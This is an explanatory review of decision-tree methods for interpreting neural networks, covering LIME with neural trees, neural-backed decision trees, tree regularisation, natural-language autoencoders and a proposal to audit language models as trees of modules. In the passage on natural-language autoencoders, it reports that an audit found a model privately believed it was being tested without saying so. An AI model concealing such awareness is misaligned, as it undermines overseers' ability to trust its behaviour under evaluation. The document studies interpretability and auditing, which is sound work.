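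*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) describes a stricter test, taken from Geiger and colleagues, for explanations whose steps correspond to parts of the model. Researchers replace the value of one part with the value it had for another input, and check whether the explanation predicts the new output. A soft tree that has replaced a network passes easily, because anyone can set the root's gate to 0.2 and recalculate the average. Researchers can't apply the test to a tree that imitates a network, because nothing identifies which part of the network corresponds to the root.

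In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) call distilling a trained network into a simple model a "somewhat ill-posed problem". Ordinary training does not optimize a network for simplicity, so a small tree has to leave out much of what the network does.

### Small models around one input

One way to keep an imitation small is to ask less of it. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a widely used method, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model g to those outputs. Copies close to the original count for more. With f as the network and x as the input to explain, the fit minimises

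Σ π(xᵢ, x) · (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))², where π(xᵢ, x) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / σ²)

The sum is over the altered copies xᵢ, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02.

The simple model is usually linear, but *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses a close relative of the soft tree. The method fits a hard tree to the altered copies and rewrites it as a small network. Each of the l tests on the path to a leaf scores +1 if the input takes the branch toward that leaf and −1 if it doesn't, and the leaf switches on only if the total is above l − 1. (The paper prints half that threshold, which would also switch on leaves with one wrong turn when l is 3 or more.) The method then replaces the abrupt steps with the smooth function tanh and adjusts the whole network by gradient descent.

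They tested the method on a network with four hidden layers and measured fidelity as R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the simple model reproduces. A perfect fit scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

| Dataset | Linear model | Hard tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
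| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree has the best fidelity on seven of the eight datasets. The linear model is clearly better on Ames Housing, presumably because house prices vary almost linearly when the inputs change only slightly. Even where the neural tree is best, its fidelity is sometimes low. On Digits, it leaves 42% of the variation in the network's output unexplained, even for inputs close to a single image.

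The explanations also vary more from run to run than the linear model's. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated the procedure on Digits with fresh random copies, the feature importances for the same prediction had an average cosine similarity of 0.816, compared with 0.980 for the linear model. They argue that the extra variation can raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but a user who runs the method once can't tell whether that run gave a faithful explanation.

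Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also prove that, for a single fitted neural tree, the importances change continuously with the input. But LIME fits a new tree for every input, so the proof doesn't guarantee that similar inputs get similar explanations. In their measurements of nearby inputs, the neural tree's explanations were the most consistent of the three on only four of the eight datasets.

The fidelity scores measure the sum over all the leaves, so it is also unclear how far they apply to the single path or list of importances that a person reads. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos write that users can trace a path through the tree, and that softening the tests doesn't obscure it. But their tests start out very soft. A feature 0.1 above its threshold gives tanh(0.1), or about 0.10, where the hard test would give 1.

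### One tree for every input

Wu and colleagues object more generally that a user can't tell how far a local explanation extends. Suppose a network has learned to compute x². A linear fit near x = 1 has a slope of about 2, and one near x = −1 has a slope of about −2. Neither fit shows where the slope changes sign. The exact tree that Aytekin extracted from such a network shows that this happens at x = 0.11.

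A single tree for all inputs can also prove things that no number of local fits can. If no gate in a soft tree gives any weight to age, and no other feature is calculated from it, then age never affects the tree's output. A thousand local explanations that leave out age would make it likely that a network ignores age too, but age could still affect its output for the next applicant.

This advantage is complete only when the tree makes the decisions. If the tree imitates a network, the proof about age applies to the tree and not to the network. A local fit may well be more accurate for the case being explained, because it has to match the network only in one small area.

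### A tree as the last layer

The trees discussed so far are separate from the network. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) puts a tree inside the network, in a design called a neural-backed decision tree. The network still turns an image into a list of features z, and the tree replaces only the last layer.

An ordinary last layer holds one list of weights wₖ for each class k and gives the class a score of wₖ·z. Wan and colleagues build the tree from these weights:

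1. Make each class a leaf, with wₖ as its weights.
2. Group the classes with the most similar weights into pairs, then group the groups, until everything joins at the root.
3. Give each internal node the average of the weights of all the leaves below it.

At a node whose children have weights n_left and n_right, a softmax over the two scores gives the probability of the right branch:

p_right = σ((n_right − n_left)·z)

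This is an oblique gate with no constant, so the last layer is a soft tree that takes z as its input. The probabilities along each path multiply as usual, and the most probable leaf determines the class. Averaging over the leaves would always give the same class as the most probable leaf, because each class has exactly one leaf.

If the class scores are 4 for cat, 2 for dog, and 3.5 each for car and truck, the animal node has a score of 3 and the vehicle node 3.5, because a node's score is the average of the scores below it. The root then gives animals a probability of 0.38 and vehicles 0.62. Within the animal node, cat has a probability of 0.88, while car and truck each have 0.5 within the vehicle node. The leaf for cat therefore has a probability of 0.38 × 0.88 = 0.33, and the leaves for car and truck each have 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.31. The tree predicts cat, as the original layer would, whereas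 the greedy path would have ended at a vehicle.

Rearranging the last layer alone lowered one network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 75.92% to 61.93%. Wan and colleagues therefore add the cross-entropy of the tree's output to the training loss, with a weight that rises during training, which brought the accuracy up to 77.09%. The resulting tree describes the retrained network rather than the original.

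With this extra training, the tree loses almost no accuracy. The first three rows of the table use one network design, and the last uses another.

| Images | Original last layer | Tree as last layer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 97.62% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 82.09% | 82.97% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 67.65% | 67.72% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 77.23% | 76.60% |

On CIFAR-10, single soft trees that work directly on the pixels are about 30 percentage points less accurate than trees that use a neural network's features. The difference comes from those features, which are as opaque as they were without the tree. In ResNet18, one of the smaller networks that Wan and colleagues used, the tree organises only the last layer, which for ten classes has about 5,000 of the roughly 11 million parameters, or 0.05%.

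The node names also need caution, because they describe the classes below a node rather than what its gate responds to. Wan and colleagues label each node with the most specific noun that covers all those classes, such as "mammal" for cat and dog. To check the labels, they tested the tree on images from classes it had not been trained on. The gate between animals and vehicles sent 74.8% of them the right way, compared with 66.1% for the original network's predictions. So the gate has learned something broader than its ten training classes, but it still misplaces about a quarter of the unfamiliar images.

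### Did the tree help people?

Wan and colleagues ran three surveys that compared the tree's explanations with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a prediction. In one survey, people saw explanations for three images and had to find the one the model had misclassified. They found it in 237 of 600 responses with the tree and in 87 of 600 with saliency maps.

Wan and colleagues describe this as nearly three times better, but guessing among three images would give 200 correct responses. The tree's 237 is therefore only a little better than chance, and the saliency maps seem to have misled people. The survey did not show the tree's last decision, where about 37% of its errors occur. If people could only guess in those cases, they found about 43% of the remaining errors.

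In another survey, people classified images so blurred that they were right only 27.2% of the time without help. For each image, they then saw a prediction from the tree and a different one from the original network. People favoured the tree, agreeing with it in 52% of responses and with the network in 28%, although each model was right for 30% of the images. Their accuracy rose to 42.5%. It could have reached only about 32% at most if they had followed the models without regard to which was right, so they did use some judgement.

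Wan and colleagues count this as an improvement in trust, but it looks more like the problem Kim and colleagues found with ProtoTree, where explanations made people accept wrong predictions as readily as right ones. The results of the last survey also suggest this problem. Among people who preferred one model's explanation, 65.9% chose the tree's overall, but 73.5% chose it when the prediction was wrong.

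The tree was more convincing as a way to find doubtful labels. If one gate on a path is close to an even split while the others are nearly certain, the image may fit two classes equally well. Wan and colleagues searched ImageNet for the most extreme cases and judged that half of the images they display contain two objects, either of which could have been the label.

### Training a network to resemble a tree

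Wu and colleagues leave the network's structure alone and change what it learns. Their method, tree regularisation, penalises a network during training if a hard tree would need long paths to imitate it. The training loss is

prediction error + λ · Ω(θ)

where θ stands for all the network's weights and λ for the strength of the penalty. To find Ω(θ), an algorithm fits a hard tree with univariate splits to the network's own predictions and counts the average number of tests on a path.

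Fitting a hard tree is not differentiable, so Wu and colleagues train another network to estimate the path length Ω(θ) from the weights θ. They train it on weights recorded during training, weights from other training runs and randomly chosen weights, each paired with the true path length.

In one experiment with artificial data, a recurrent network read 14 yes-or-no features at each step of a sequence. The right answer was "yes" when feature 1 was on and the hidden process that generated the data was in its first state. The tree that imitated the network had nine tests under a weak penalty and three under a penalty 1,000 times stronger. The smaller tree answered "yes" when features 1 and 4 were on and feature 5 was off.

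Wu and colleagues write that this tree recovers the true process, but it only comes close. In the first state, feature 4 is on only half of the time, so the rule misses about half of the cases that should be "yes". The published trees are consistent with this, since the weakly penalised network answered "yes" at 1,103 of 5,000 steps and the strongly penalised one at 587. The penalty shortened the explanation partly by making the network answer "yes" less often.

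Tree regularisation nevertheless addresses the difficulty of distilling a finished network by pushing the network to be simpler during training. The network still makes the predictions and the tree only approximates them, but it should leave out less. When a single small tree would lose too much accuracy, Wu and colleagues fit a separate tree in each of several regions that people choose in advance, such as different categories of intensive-care patient. Unlike the neighbourhoods in LIME, these regions have boundaries that a doctor knows.

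The method doesn't extend easily to large models. Wu and colleagues report that it works for networks with hundreds of units. Their smallest demonstration fed all of a network's roughly 11,400 parameters into an estimator with 25 hidden units. The estimator therefore had about 285,000 weights, 25 times as many as the network it was meant to simplify. With the same design, a language model with a billion parameters would need an estimator with 25 billion weights.

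### Where does direct study stand?

Researchers can also study a network's internals directly. The most ambitious version of this work, mechanistic interpretability, aims to break a network into understandable parts and explain how they produce its behaviour. A complete account of this kind would explain a network as fully as a soft tree's formula explains the tree, and in more meaningful terms.

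*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain networks fully to safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems.

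In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe in words a list of numbers from inside the model. They train another copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Both copies receive a greater reward the closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

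No tree has produced a finding of this kind about a large language model. But unlike a list of gates, the description reports what one internal state contains, and a reader can't use it to work out the model's next word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their findings with independent methods. A description could in principle help to rebuild the numbers and still mislead a human reader.

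Researchers disagree about how hard it is to explain a network fully. Seet and colleagues hold that networks represent several unrelated concepts in the same units because they have more concepts than units, which would leave no unit with a clear function. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread the best-known evidence for this. The last layer of an early image model had almost no understandable units, but Cammarata finds that with ordinary design improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. The essay extends the argument to models with up to trillions of parameters and presents it as a working hypothesis.

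Related evidence comes from Goodfire, where Cammarata works. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of unit activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%, but testingthewaters doubts whether anyone can know if this holds for commercial models with unpublished designs. Even if it does, in a model with a million active units, the remaining 8% would be 80,000 units for a single word, and knowing what each one responds to would not explain how they work together.

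Researchers who use tools that study a network directly can also find meaning where there is none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

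A soft tree with random weights would be a useful control for the same reason. The list of its gates would still describe its calculations correctly, which is an advantage over most tools for networks, but that wouldn't make people's interpretations of the gates correct. People might well see patterns in pictures of the random gates, and nobody who has interpreted a trained tree's filters seems to have checked for this.

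### The alignment argument for trees

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have hoped for more from trees because a model made of separate, readable decisions would let developers inspect a powerful system's reasoning before deploying it. Developers want to do this because they can't simulate every situation the system will meet. Kalra and Brown's small reward trees similarly revealed a fault before any agent had acted on it.

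A 2021 proposal on the forum LessWrong, *Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, applies this to language models. It suggests arranging a network as a tree of modules, each small enough for experts to audit. Each module would have about 50,000 parameters, because researchers had understood and rebuilt by hand a piece of an image model of about that size. If a branch proved harmful, developers could remove it or retrain it with the data that had passed through it. The tree would probably perform slightly worse than the original network, a loss the proposal calls an "interpretability tax" that companies might accept in return for lower risk.

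The plan was to copy the layers of the small version of GPT-2, an early language model, into a tree with random splits, then improve the splits through further training. Word clouds would show which words were unusually common in the text reaching each node. Like the labels in a neural-backed tree, a word cloud describes a node's inputs but doesn't show what the node does with them.

The number of modules is a serious obstacle. GPT-2's small version has about 124 million parameters, or nearly 2,500 modules of 50,000 parameters each. At one working day per module, an audit would take one person about ten years. A hypothetical model with 300 trillion parameters would still have about 500,000 modules under the proposal's assumptions that experts will learn to handle modules ten times as large and that compression will shrink the model a thousandfold. Auditing them at the same rate would take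 2,000 years. AI systems could do some of the auditing, but then people would have to trust those systems. Faults can also arise from interactions between modules that each look harmless, and 2,500 modules form about three million pairs.

A tree small enough to read as a whole can't do what a language model does. Seet and colleagues attribute this to the limited power of tests on single features, which suit tables but not images or language. Better tests would not be enough, because the leaves also limit the tree. In a tree that predicts the next word, each leaf stores a fixed probability for every word. Whether the tree averages its leaves or answers from a single one, it can give a word a probability above one half only if some leaf does, and no leaf can do that for more than one word. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 words and word fragments, so a tree that could predict each of them with that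 much confidence would need at least 50,257 leaves, whatever tests its gates use.

A neural-backed tree could have one leaf for each word, and a balanced one would need only about 16 gates on each path. But the tree would only sort the vocabulary. The network underneath would still compute what the preceding text means, which is the part alignment researchers most want to inspect.

Seet and colleagues consider a compromise in which a tree may use complex tests but is penalized during training for every interaction between features. They expect such a tree to train too slowly to compete with networks, because the number of possible tests grows exponentially. They also doubt that companies would give up performance for interpretability alone, which is a problem for any plan that relies on an interpretability tax.

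Progress in studying networks directly could make soft trees more useful. If Cammarata is right that most units in large networks have a recognisable meaning, a soft tree could use a few of those units as its features. Its gates would then be much easier to read than those of a neural-backed tree, but most of the explanation would come from the work that established what the units mean.
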